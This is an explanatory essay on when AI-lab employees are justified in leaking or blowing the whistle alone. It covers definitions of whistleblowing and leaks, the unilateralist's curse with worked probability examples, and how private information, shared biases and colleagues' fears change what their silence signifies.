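# Whistleblowing and leaking at AI labs: when is acting alone justified?

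## What counts as whistleblowing or leaking at an AI lab

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who tells someone able to act about conduct they believe is illegal, dangerous or illegitimate. A leak is the unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever the motive and whether or not the information shows wrongdoing. Many disclosures are both whistleblowing and leaks, and many are only one. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), hold most of the evidence about the risks of their own systems, and their employees are among the few people who see it.

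### Whistleblowing

Most research starts from a 1985 definition. *Organizational Dissidence*, by the management scholars Near and Miceli, defines whistleblowing as disclosure by an organisation's current or former members of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. A journalist who uncovers the same facts from outside is therefore not a whistleblower. Neither is a chief executive who halts an unsafe product, because on Near and Miceli's account a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and has to rely on someone else's power. People whose job is to report wrongdoing, such as internal auditors, can still qualify. Near and Miceli mention a US Defense Department auditor who reported overcharging for aircraft parts and said he was then transferred against his will.

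"Illegitimate" is the hardest word in the definition. Near and Miceli take its meaning from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an activity is legitimate when the organisation's members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, and this became illegitimate when employees stopped accepting the rule. An employee who only suggests improvements to a practice they dislike is dissenting, but not whistleblowing. Near and Miceli leave it to the whistleblower to judge whether a practice is illegitimate, so a person can sincerely blow the whistle, meet every part of the definition, and be wrong about the facts.

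A definition limited to illegal acts would miss much of what worries employees at AI labs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. That may be plainly risky and still break no law. Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* covers such cases by including misconduct that is only a potential danger to the public interest, and the word "dangerous" in the definition above covers them too. A researcher who says that the lab skipped tests it had publicly promised is blowing the whistle, but suggesting that the lab train its models on different data doesn't count. Employees who believe that the whole enterprise is reckless, at a company that does exactly what it has announced, are harder to classify.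 They may well think the practice illegitimate, but they have little to disclose beyond that opinion.

Scholars also disagree about who must receive the information. According to King (1999), Farrell and Petersen (1982) count only reports that reach someone outside the organisation, whereas Near and Miceli include internal reports because a complaint that bypasses the immediate supervisor already challenges the chain of command, whether it goes to an ombudsman or a newspaper. The broader definition suits AI labs better. An employee who writes to the board has already put their own judgment above a manager's, and deciding when that is justified requires comparing it with calling a reporter.

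### Leaks

"Leak" has no agreed meaning either. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a law professor's study of leaks from the US government, offers a working definition. A leak is an insider's targeted disclosure of confidential information to a member of the media. Law, policy or convention must generally forbid the disclosure, and the insider must make it outside any formal process and expect to stay anonymous. A signed memoir does not count, because its source is known.

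Pozen's conditions for a leak fit Washington, but two of them, disclosure to a journalist and anonymity, fit AI labs badly. An engineer might give a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to a rival company instead of a journalist, and a researcher might post an internal memo under their own name. Both disclosures still count as leaks here because they release confidential information without permission. Whether someone had permission can be unclear. Pozen found that much of what people call leaking in government falls between full authorisation and none, and he coined the word "pleak" for it, a cross between a leak and a planted story.

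Other writers draw the line by motive or by content. Ash, a commentator quoted by VOA, says leakers use the same means as anonymous whistleblowers but often have less high-minded intentions. The Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, describes a leaker as an anonymous source of unauthorised, often sensitive information, and a whistleblower as a worker whose information shows serious wrongdoing or abuse of trust. Veeneman reports these descriptions in *Leaking vs. Whistleblowing*, which begins with Mark Felt, who fits both. Felt was second-in-command at the FBI and secretly guided a *Washington Post* reporter through the Watergate affair in the 1970s.

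The definitions should leave out motive because outsiders can seldom check it, and a bad motive does not make a claim false. Near and Miceli open with a disgruntled employee who tells the press that managers refuse to fix flaws in a nuclear plant. People may attribute the complaint to resentment, but the flaws may still be real. The definitions should also leave out proof. If only people whose information really shows wrongdoing counted as whistleblowers, they would be right by definition, and nobody could ask how often whistleblowers are mistaken.

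The choice of word has consequences, though. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, quoted by Veeneman, calls "leaker" a pejorative label that discredits both the source and the information. The American Constitution Society (2018) published a similar argument that talk of "leaking" may frighten civil servants out of reporting serious misconduct they have witnessed. Pozen uses the word neutrally to describe how information got out, so calling something a leak in this sense doesn't imply that it was right or wrong.

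| What happens | Whistleblowing? | Leak? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the board that managers hid a failed test | Yes | No |
| The same researcher gives the confidential test report to a newspaper | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer tells a reporter the secret launch date of a product | No | Yes |
| A manager resigns and publishes an essay arguing that the company moves too fast, with no internal facts in it | No | No |
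| A misconfigured server exposes draft announcements | No | No |

### Resignations, open letters and accidents

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "voice" (speaking up) and "exit" (leaving) as responses to an organisation that has gone wrong. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. A public resignation combines voice and exit, and whether it counts as whistleblowing depends on what the employee says. An employee who says only that they have lost confidence in the leadership is giving an opinion. If they add that the company ignored a particular warning, they are blowing the whistle, and they are also leaking if the warning was confidential.

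An open letter can also contain no internal facts. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter named risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction, but only in general terms, and described no particular test or incident. The signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. A critic at a Northwestern University centre on AI safety, writing in CASMI's *The Open Letter*, found this disappointing because the former employees seemed more worried about a piece of paper they had signed than about the dangers of the technology. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), who advocate legal protection, call the signers whistleblowers in *Whistleblower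 protections for AI employees*. The label fits if the practice they disclosed was the contracts, but the letter hardly qualifies as a report of a specific danger inside a lab. Unlike most disclosures, it also required thirteen people to agree on the wording before anything became public.

In an accidental exposure, nobody inside the company decides to disclose anything. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had been developing a model called Claude Mythos, after descriptions of it turned up in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. The company then confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers. Days later, Anthropic accidentally released around 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code (Nolan, 2026). The press called both events leaks, and such an accident can do as much damage as a deliberate release. But no employee chose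 to disclose the information, so there is no such choice to justify or condemn.

### Three dimensions of a disclosure

Since the labels leave so much open, it helps to describe any disclosure by what it reveals, to whom, and who makes it.

A disclosure may reveal misconduct, such as managers hiding a test result from the board. It may also reveal a safety finding, such as that a model can help a novice carry out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone has behaved badly. Other disclosures contain technical detail, such as how the company trained the model or how a user can get around its safeguards, or simply an opinion. A charge of misconduct does unjust harm if it is false, while technical detail can do harm because it is true. A single document often mixes these kinds of content, but a person can sometimes separate them. Wilson and colleagues argue that the way a lab runs its safety tests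 might be a trade secret (confidential business information that gives a company an edge over competitors), but the finding that a model poses a substantial risk may not be. An employee could then report the finding and leave out the method.

Wilson and colleagues divide the recipients of a disclosure into three levels: the employer, a government body, and the public, meaning anyone else. These levels are coarse for an AI lab. The employer level includes both line managers and the board, which have very different powers, and the board may never have heard what a manager knows. The public level includes both newspapers and outside evaluators, organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and may be able to assess a technical claim without publishing it. Hilton and colleagues instead asked for separate routes to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant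 expertise.

The person making the disclosure may be a current or former employee, and may be named or anonymous. Whether contractors count is less clear. Near and Miceli include anyone whose actions the organisation controls, and Wilson and colleagues want legal protection to cover subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that wider coverage costs companies more, since they may have to build extra reporting channels. Anonymity can also be partial. Felt hid his identity from the public but not from his reporter, and six of the thirteen signers in 2024 withheld their names but stated that they worked, or had worked, at OpenAI. Near and Miceli note that anonymity may affect how far people believe a report, and one reason is that readers cannot ask what an unnamed source was in a position to know.

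### What insiders know

Bommasani and colleagues write that most of what the public learns about an AI developer's practices comes from what the developer chooses to disclose. They draw on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they make public. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the companies do to reduce them. These scores are two years old and measure openness rather than safety, since a company may take precautions that it never describes.

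Employees can see some of what is missing. They may know unpublished test results and how thorough the tests were. When a company cites an outside evaluation, they may know how many days the evaluators had with the model, whether the company paid them, and what it forbade them to say. They hear of security incidents, such as attempts to steal model weights. Bommasani and colleagues found it unclear from outside whether leading developers use even basic defences like access controls and insider-threat detection. Some employees attend the meetings where managers decide to release a model, and hear objections that the announcement leaves out. Employees also work with models that are still secret, as Claude Mythos was until the data store came to light.

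This knowledge is real but incomplete. A researcher who has seen an alarming test result may not know that another team fixed the problem a week later. Near and Miceli observe that an organisation and a whistleblower can disagree about the same activity because either one may have information that the other lacks. Incomplete knowledge can also lead someone to underestimate a problem. Wilson and colleagues describe employees of the aircraft maker Boeing who had each noticed safety hazards but did not know of one another, so none of them could show how widespread the problem was.

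### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and vested equity

A *confidentiality agreement*, or non-disclosure agreement, is a promise not to reveal non-public information learned at work. Companies use these agreements to protect trade secrets, and a broadly worded one also covers evidence of danger.

A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. A former employee bound by one could break it by writing that the company's published safety policy is weak.

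*Equity* is a stake in the company, held as shares or share-like units, and it can make up a large part of a person's pay at a young technology firm. Employees usually earn it gradually, or "vest" it. Someone who receives 4,000 units that vest evenly over four years has earned 3,000 of them after three. Those 3,000 are *vested equity*, pay for work already done. If a company makes departing staff sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity, anyone who wants to stay free to criticize the company must give up that pay. Staff at OpenAI felt pressed to sign such agreements before the company dropped the practice.

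### The question

Someone who discloses alone overrides the judgment of colleagues and managers, many of whom may know the same facts and have decided not to speak, and even a well-meaning person can be wrong. When many well-meaning people could each make the same disclosure, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to go ahead. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Yet law and custom often protect people who disclose alone.

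Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that people often treat whistleblowing as a wrong that needs a justification. But whistleblowers so often suffer demotion, bullying, dismissal or even prison that one may ask whether whistleblowing goes beyond what duty requires.

By the end, a reader should be able to judge whether the curse applies to a particular disclosure and how far the person's private information weakens it. The reader should also be able to estimate how likely the person's claim is to be right, what harm the information could do if it spread, and which recipient could act on it at the least risk. For a past disclosure, the reader should be able to judge whether the person chose well given what they knew at the time, regardless of how things turned out.

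## The unilateralist's curse, step by step

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) set out the standard version of the argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of people who can each take some action alone, even though it affects everyone. All of them want the common good, and they disagree only about whether the action would serve it. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

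### The model

Suppose N employees of a lab have read the same confidential document, and any of them could send it to a newspaper. Let V* be the true value of sending it, meaning the total benefit to everyone minus the total harm. Nobody knows V*, so each employee makes an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent of each other, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. Each employee sends the document if their estimate is above zero.

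Now suppose the disclosure would be harmful, so V* is below zero. An employee sends the document by mistake only if their error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means that d is greater than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The employee then holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all N employees hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability P that at least one of them sends the document is therefore

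P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error of judgment. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single employee discloses by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that someone discloses is 50% with four employees, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. The chance rises because more people could make a large error, even though each person's judgment is as good as the single employee's.

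If V* = +1, disclosure is useful, and the document stays secret only if every employee underestimates its value by enough to decide against disclosing it. With five employees, the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. Adding people who can disclose therefore makes harmful disclosures much more likely but useful ones only slightly more likely.

The result depends on how large the harm is compared with the errors. If V* = −2, a group of five makes the mistake 11% of the time instead of 58%. Halving everyone's errors while leaving the harm at −1 has the same effect, so better information reduces the risk. But unless there is a limit to how wrong people can be, P still approaches 100% as the group grows.

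This can happen even if no one is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues contrast the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about why groups can judge well. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but when anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high, and increasingly so as the group grows.

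### The winner's curse

The argument comes from auction theory. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them, and each relies on its own survey. If the surveys are right on average, the highest estimate is probably too high, and the company that made it wins the auction and overpays. This is the *winner's curse*. A careful bidder offers less than its own estimate suggests, because it will win only if everyone else has estimated lower. An overoptimistic bidder mostly loses its own money, whereas someone who is too optimistic about a disclosure may harm other people.

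People do not correct for the winner's curse enough. Holt and Sherman (1994) ran experiments in which buyers bid for an item whose value only the seller knew, so a seller's acceptance was a sign that the item was worth little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) lists the average bid as 3.78, when buyers who reasoned correctly about the seller would have bid about 3.00. In a version without this problem, the average bid was 2.03 and the correct one about 2.00. The buyers could evidently work out a sensible bid, but they failed to consider what the seller's acceptance would imply about the item's value.

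*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested the unilateralist's curse more directly in eight experiments with 1,518 people. Some were economic games with members of the public, and others put hypothetical cases to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information. Participants usually acted too often, because they went ahead when acting looked only slightly better than not acting, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The curse may therefore be weaker than the formula suggests when only a handful of people could make a grave disclosure.

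### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this situation should be less willing to act alone, by enough to be expected to cancel the curse if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to follow it.

The employees can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This often removes the disagreement, and where it does not, they can at least see how unusual their own views are. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for the moral interests of AI systems, gives an example of how much checking can help. If ten organisations each judge correctly 90% of the time, all ten will avoid a harmful act only about 35% of the time. If criticism from their own staff and then from outsiders cuts each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, the figure rises to about 74%. Pooling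 is harder when the act is a disclosure, because an employee may not know who else has seen the document, and asking colleagues about a dangerous finding already spreads it.

*Correcting one's own estimate.* Someone who cannot consult anyone can still reason like the careful bidder. Their decision makes a difference only if nobody else discloses, so they should ask how good the disclosure would be if everyone else who could make it had decided against it. This means raising their *action threshold*, which is how good a disclosure must look before they make it. The best threshold T maximizes the average of V × (1 − F(T − V)^N) over all the values V that the act might have.

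The best threshold is zero for one person, and Bostrom and colleagues find that it rises to about 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. They assume that the true values of possible acts and people's errors in estimating them both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the errors are independent, and that everyone knows all this and uses the same threshold. With four people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance of a disclosure with V* = −1 from 50% to about 9%, while one with V* = +1 still happens about 94% of the time. Nobody at a lab can measure V* on such a scale, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the calculation will usually be infeasible. Even so, the presence of just a few other people with the same opportunity is a reason for much more caution.

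This correction has limits even for perfect reasoners. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that if everyone interpreted the others' silence as a warning, they would all stay silent, and their silence would then carry no information about the act. To avoid this, each person with a favourable impression should act only some of the time. In the post's example, fifteen scientists are deciding whether to publish a risky paper, and each has an impression of its value that is right 75% of the time. Each scientist who thinks publication would be good should then go ahead with a probability of about 15%. On these assumptions, they still publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all simply follow their impressions. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so talking to the others works much better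 than reasoning alone.

The essay on digital minds applies the same reasoning to timing. If someone discloses long before anyone else would have, that is some evidence that they disclosed too early.

*Deferring to a group.* People can also keep their own opinion and let a rule decide whether they act on it. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even a silly rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would cancel the curse, because the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be the most optimistic. More sensible rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, when a vote is impossible, to act only if one thinks a majority would agree. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety.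 The pause held until a 1975 conference produced guidelines. But laws and customs may themselves be biased, as Bostrom and colleagues admit, and holding a vote requires deciding who can take part.

The table applies the model to five people under different rules, with the same normal errors as before.

| How five people decide | A harmful disclosure (V* = −1) happens | A useful disclosure (V* = +1) does not happen |
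|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

### When one person can block

The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse, when a group can act only if everyone agrees and any one member can stop it. The member with the most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues call this *spoiling* and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from a mistaken estimate of the common good.

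Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that letting any one person block an action creates the same mathematical problem as letting any one person take it, with the direction reversed. A safety team that will publish a warning only if every member consents is therefore still subject to the curse. With five members, it will suppress a useful warning as often as five people acting alone would release a harmful one. The principle of conformity applies here too, so a lone objector should be slower to object.

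The same act can also fit both descriptions. An employee who tells a regulator about a failed test makes a disclosure, and if the report halts a product launch, the employee has also spoiled the launch. Either way, one person has overridden the rest and should ask whether they are the most mistaken member of the group.

### Daniel Ellsberg

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War, to the press. Most of the people cleared to read the papers presumably did not think leaking them would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have expected to lose, so the principle seems to forbid his leak. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, also considers Galileo.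 By the same reasoning, he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. Bostrom and colleagues call this implication embarrassing for their argument.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers three replies to this objection. One is that people may remember solo acts selectively, perhaps because the successes were rarer than the failures but more spectacular. This is possible, but the paper does not count cases, so the reply only weakens the objection.

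Another reply is that Ellsberg may have imagined the wrong electorate. The American public and opponents of the war around the world might have valued the leak most, though they had no power to make it, and he might have won if they had a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out in a footnote that outsiders cannot vote sensibly on releasing a document they have not read, and that showing it to them would be releasing it. They suggest imagining that the outsiders knew the contents, and asking whether they would want the document released in the real world, where few people know what it says. This test is useful, but it relies on the imagination of someone who already favours disclosure, and someone who can choose the voters can usually find some who agree with them. The electorate is easier to defend if it consists of everyone the disclosure would affect, including those it would hurt.

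The last reply is that other forces may already discourage people from acting alone. The curse produces too many solo acts and deference to authority produces too few, so the two may partly cancel out, and correcting only for the curse could make matters worse. Suppose that fear of dismissal already keeps four employees silent unless their estimates exceed 1, which is the best threshold for four people. If they then read about the curse and raise their threshold to 2, a disclosure with V* = +1 will happen only about half the time, instead of 94%. This is a large concession, because nobody can tell how much extra caution a person needs without knowing how cautious they already are. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the principle should be decisive only where the curse is stronger than the forces against acting alone.

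The 2013 version also warns that the principle could help powerful groups that do harm. In its example, each boss in a criminal cartel could destroy the cartel by withdrawing. If every boss thinks the cartel is good for everyone and defers to the others, the cartel survives and society is worse off. Conformity would likewise benefit a company whose managers sincerely believe that a cover-up is for the best.

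### Does the curse matter in practice?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even though many competing chemists are in the same position, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but a market economy benefits when people try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing: for small risks of extreme harm, in badly regulated areas, and for new technologies. He names future AI, not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

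Armstrong writes about people who launch projects, but his reasoning also applies to disclosures. If an employee reports a concern to a body that investigates before it acts, the investigation can catch a mistake, as in the drug trials. There is no such check after someone posts a document online.

Hornbein (2020) goes further in a LessWrong essay, *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*. He argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends, lawsuits and imprisonment, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress even more. He lists people who did great good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery in the United States, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who campaigned for hand-washing in hospitals. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, Hornbein thinks people should argue from the specific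 harms. This is good advice for anyone judging a particular leak, but his list contains only successes, so it does not answer the point about selective memory. One commenter replied that acting alone may suddenly stop being good, because technology now lets individuals do far more damage.

Another commenter gave a better answer to the Ellsberg case. The model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. If people hold back because they have different values or something to lose, their silence is not good evidence that the act is harmful, and it no longer follows that solo acts happen too often. The commenter argued that most of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in the conduct the papers revealed. Tubman's opponents did not share her goals either. This explains how Ellsberg could have been right to ignore his colleagues' silence even though the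 mathematics of the curse is correct. It does not show that his leak was good, and an employee using the same defence needs some reason, beyond the disagreement itself, to think that their colleagues are silent out of self-interest.

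## Does the argument apply to someone with private information?

Private information is evidence that only one or a few of the people affected hold. An employee thinking of leaking a file may feel that having such information exempts them from the unilateralist's curse, and sometimes they are right. The formula for the curse assumes that many people judge the same act on comparable evidence, that their errors are independent, and that they all want the common good. Each of these assumptions can fail at an AI lab.

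Bostrom and colleagues hint at such a test in a note on Galileo. They say it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did, and that one may doubt whether everyone involved wanted the common good. Beyond this note and their discussion of Ellsberg, there seems to be little published work on whether the curse applies to whistleblowers. The reasoning below therefore extends their model to AI labs, and its numbers are illustrative.

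### How many people have judged the same evidence?

Suppose a disclosure would do harm twice the size of a typical error of judgment (V* = −2). If only one employee has the file, the chance that they misjudge the harm and disclose the file is about 2%. If fifty employees have it and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one discloses it is about 68%. The employee who acts has the same evidence in both cases, but among fifty they are probably one of those who misjudged it most.

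The unilateralist's curse does not apply to an employee who is the only person to have seen a test result. Nobody else could have disclosed the result, so colleagues' silence is no evidence of whether disclosure is wise. The employee can still be wrong, but no more often than anyone else who decides alone.

The relevant number is how many people have formed a view of the material, which may be much smaller than the number with access. If fifty people can open a folder but only three have read the report inside, the relevant number is three.

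Colleagues may have seen different evidence. Suppose five people read a summary stating that a model passed its safety tests, while a sixth person ran the tests and knows that the team dropped the hardest ones. The five have not decided against disclosing the dropped tests, because they don't know about them. The tester should ask whether they would support disclosure if they knew. If they would, the disagreement comes from a difference in evidence, and the tester has little reason to defer to them. The unilateralist's curse applies if the five know about the dropped tests and still disagree, because they are then judging the same evidence differently.

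Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. But they drew their cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, nearly all of whom got their information out, so their sample cannot show how many other insiders felt just as well informed and were mistaken.

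Other people may also have information that seems private. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and so perhaps for an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he decided to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. An AI researcher who discovers a dangerous ability in a secret model is in a similar position if rival labs are likely to find it within months, because researchers the employee has never met could then reveal it too.

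### When colleagues make the same mistake

The formula treats each person's error as independent, but people at one company read the same internal messages, trust the same senior researchers and chose to work there for similar reasons. If the company's view of its own safety is wrong, most of them will make the same mistake.

Suppose half of the variance in each person's error (a measure of how widely errors spread) comes from something the whole group shares. For a disclosure with V* = −1, the chance that at least one of twenty employees makes it then falls from 97% to about 65%. Shared culture weakens the curse because twenty similar people behave like a smaller number of independent ones. It also makes the usual remedy, a majority vote, less reliable. A vote among five people is wrong about 3% of the time when their errors are independent, and about 11% when they share half the variance.

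A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* gives the extreme example of a population in which 90% belong to one religion and take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. Anything the guru opposes will look unilateral, even if the other 10% follow many different gurus and all agree that he is wrong. Twenty engineers who take their view of a safety test from one respected manager are much like the guru's followers. The commenter also mentions that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock gives extra weight to agreement among forecasters who don't usually agree.

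The same point applies to the people who encourage a disclosure. An employee might show a worrying result to four friends on the safety team and find them all alarmed. If all five have read the same essays and expected this danger for years, the friends' alarm adds little independent confirmation. Agreement from a product manager who had hoped to launch the model would be stronger evidence.

### Colleagues' interests and the discloser's own

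Some people stay silent to protect themselves rather than for the common good. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and dismissed staff could lose large future payouts. The company's 2024 exit agreements also put vested equity at risk (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Under such terms, someone may reasonably keep quiet even if they think a disclosure would be good for the world.

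Colleagues may also be protecting themselves from scrutiny. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models a whistleblower, hospital managers and a large group of colleagues in Britain's National Health Service. Anyone who supports the report has to give evidence, and this exposes their own conduct to investigation. In the model, a colleague supports a report only if the violation seems at least as severe as

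θ* = (1/B) × [k + φH + (s*/(1 − s*)) × Δ]

Here B is how much a colleague benefits, per unit of severity, from having supported a report that managers accept, and k is the direct burden of supporting a report, in time and friction. The term φH is the harm a colleague suffers when investigators examine that colleague's part in events. Managers accept a report only if at least a share s* of colleagues supports it. Δ is what a colleague gains by staying silent rather than supporting a report that managers dismiss. It is multiplied by 1 if managers require support from half the colleagues, and by 4 if they require it from 80%.

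A colleague can therefore fully believe a report and still not support it. Protecting the whistleblower's job does not help, because the colleague still has as much to lose. Ercole also shows that colleagues may have an incentive to compile complaints against the whistleblower, so open opposition isn't always honest disagreement. These results come from a theoretical model of hospitals, so they cannot show how often colleagues behave this way. But they fit a situation that could arise at an AI lab, where several engineers skipped the same required test and only one wants to report it.

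Other people stay silent because they doubt that speaking out would do good. In the LessWrong discussion *safety researchers should take public stance*, one commenter declined to take the public actions the post urged on lab employees. The commenter thought a ban on the most advanced AI was politically unrealistic, and did not believe that every current plan for making such AI safe was doomed. An employee who wants to speak out should take these reasons seriously. The discussion was about public advocacy, so it is only an analogy for disclosing secret evidence.

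The person who discloses may have mixed motives too. Beri and Baker inferred from interviews and press reports that at least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers they studied acted at least partly for moral reasons, and that at least a third also held a grudge. They found a wish for social status in only one case, but could not tell in ten others. Someone with a sincere moral motive can still make an inaccurate claim.

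A grudge can also distort an estimate. Suppose resentment adds half a standard deviation to how valuable a disclosure seems. For a disclosure with V* = −1, one person's chance of acting by mistake then rises from 16% to 31%. This bias doesn't depend on how many others have seen the file, so having private information doesn't protect against it. Employees can check for it by asking whether they would make the same disclosure about a manager they liked.

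### When silence is evidence

How much an employee should infer from silence depends on how likely colleagues would be to speak up if disclosure were warranted, compared with if it were not.

Suppose ten colleagues have read the same file as the employee and none has disclosed it. Before considering their silence, the employee thinks there is a 50% chance that disclosure is warranted. Each colleague decides independently and would disclose with probability 50% if disclosure were warranted and 16% if it were not. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.50^10, or about 0.1%, if disclosure is warranted, and 0.84^10, or about 17%, if it is not. Their silence therefore lowers the employee's estimate from 50% to about 0.6%.

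If fear reduces each colleague's chance of disclosing to 2% when disclosure is warranted and 0.5% when it is not, each will almost certainly stay silent either way, so their silence lowers the employee's estimate only to about 46%. The table includes two variations. In one, the ten colleagues all follow a single person's opinion, so they count as one judge. In the other, two hundred frightened colleagues have read the file.

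| Who stayed silent | Chance that each would disclose if warranted / if not | Chance that disclosure is warranted, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent colleagues with little to fear | 50% / 16% | 0.6% |
| Ten colleagues who all follow one person's opinion | 50% / 16% | 37% |
| Ten independent colleagues who are afraid | 2% / 0.5% | 46% |
| Two hundred independent colleagues who are afraid | 2% / 0.5% | 5% |

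These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such probabilities at an AI lab. The last row shows that silence is still some evidence against disclosing, even when people are afraid to speak. If disclosure were warranted, at least one person among two hundred would probably have been brave enough to make it.

The employee's own evidence also counts. Suppose an employee is 90% confident, from the file alone, that disclosure is warranted. If ten colleagues with little to fear stayed silent, that confidence should fall to about 5%. If the ten were frightened, it should fall only to about 89%. An employee who feels certain should find out what the colleagues stood to lose before dismissing their silence.

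What the colleagues decided against also matters. They may agree that a test result is alarming but think sending it to a newspaper would be reckless. Their silence towards the press is then no reason to keep the result from the board. They may also have reported it to the board or a regulator in confidence, in which case the employee is wrong to think they did nothing. If the result has been circulating for only two days, they may not have made up their minds. A colleague's answer to a direct question is usually better evidence than their silence.

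### Whose judgment counts?

An employee who imagines a vote on the disclosure could include the people able to make it, all the lab's staff, or everyone it would affect. Bostrom and colleagues leave the choice open, but note that the people able to act are often the easiest to identify. They also give an example in which this group is plainly too narrow, because two of the three people who could take an action think it would be good, while almost all of the millions it would affect think it would be bad.

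The relevant group depends on what the employee is trying to work out. To estimate how strong the curse is, they should count the people who know the material and could disclose it. For evidence about whether disclosure is wise, they should look to everyone who understands the material, including an outside evaluator who has no power to release it. When weighing benefits and harms, they should count everyone affected, whether or not those people know anything about AI.

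The whole staff is a poor choice for any of these purposes. Most employees will not have read the file, so a poll would mainly measure their trust in management. They also share a financial interest in the company that the public does not have.

Counting only the people able to act can also skew the result. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people may be unable to act only because they thought the act was a bad idea and never acquired the means. An employee who turned down access to a dangerous finding because they thought fewer people should have it has in effect judged against releasing it, but this count would leave them out.

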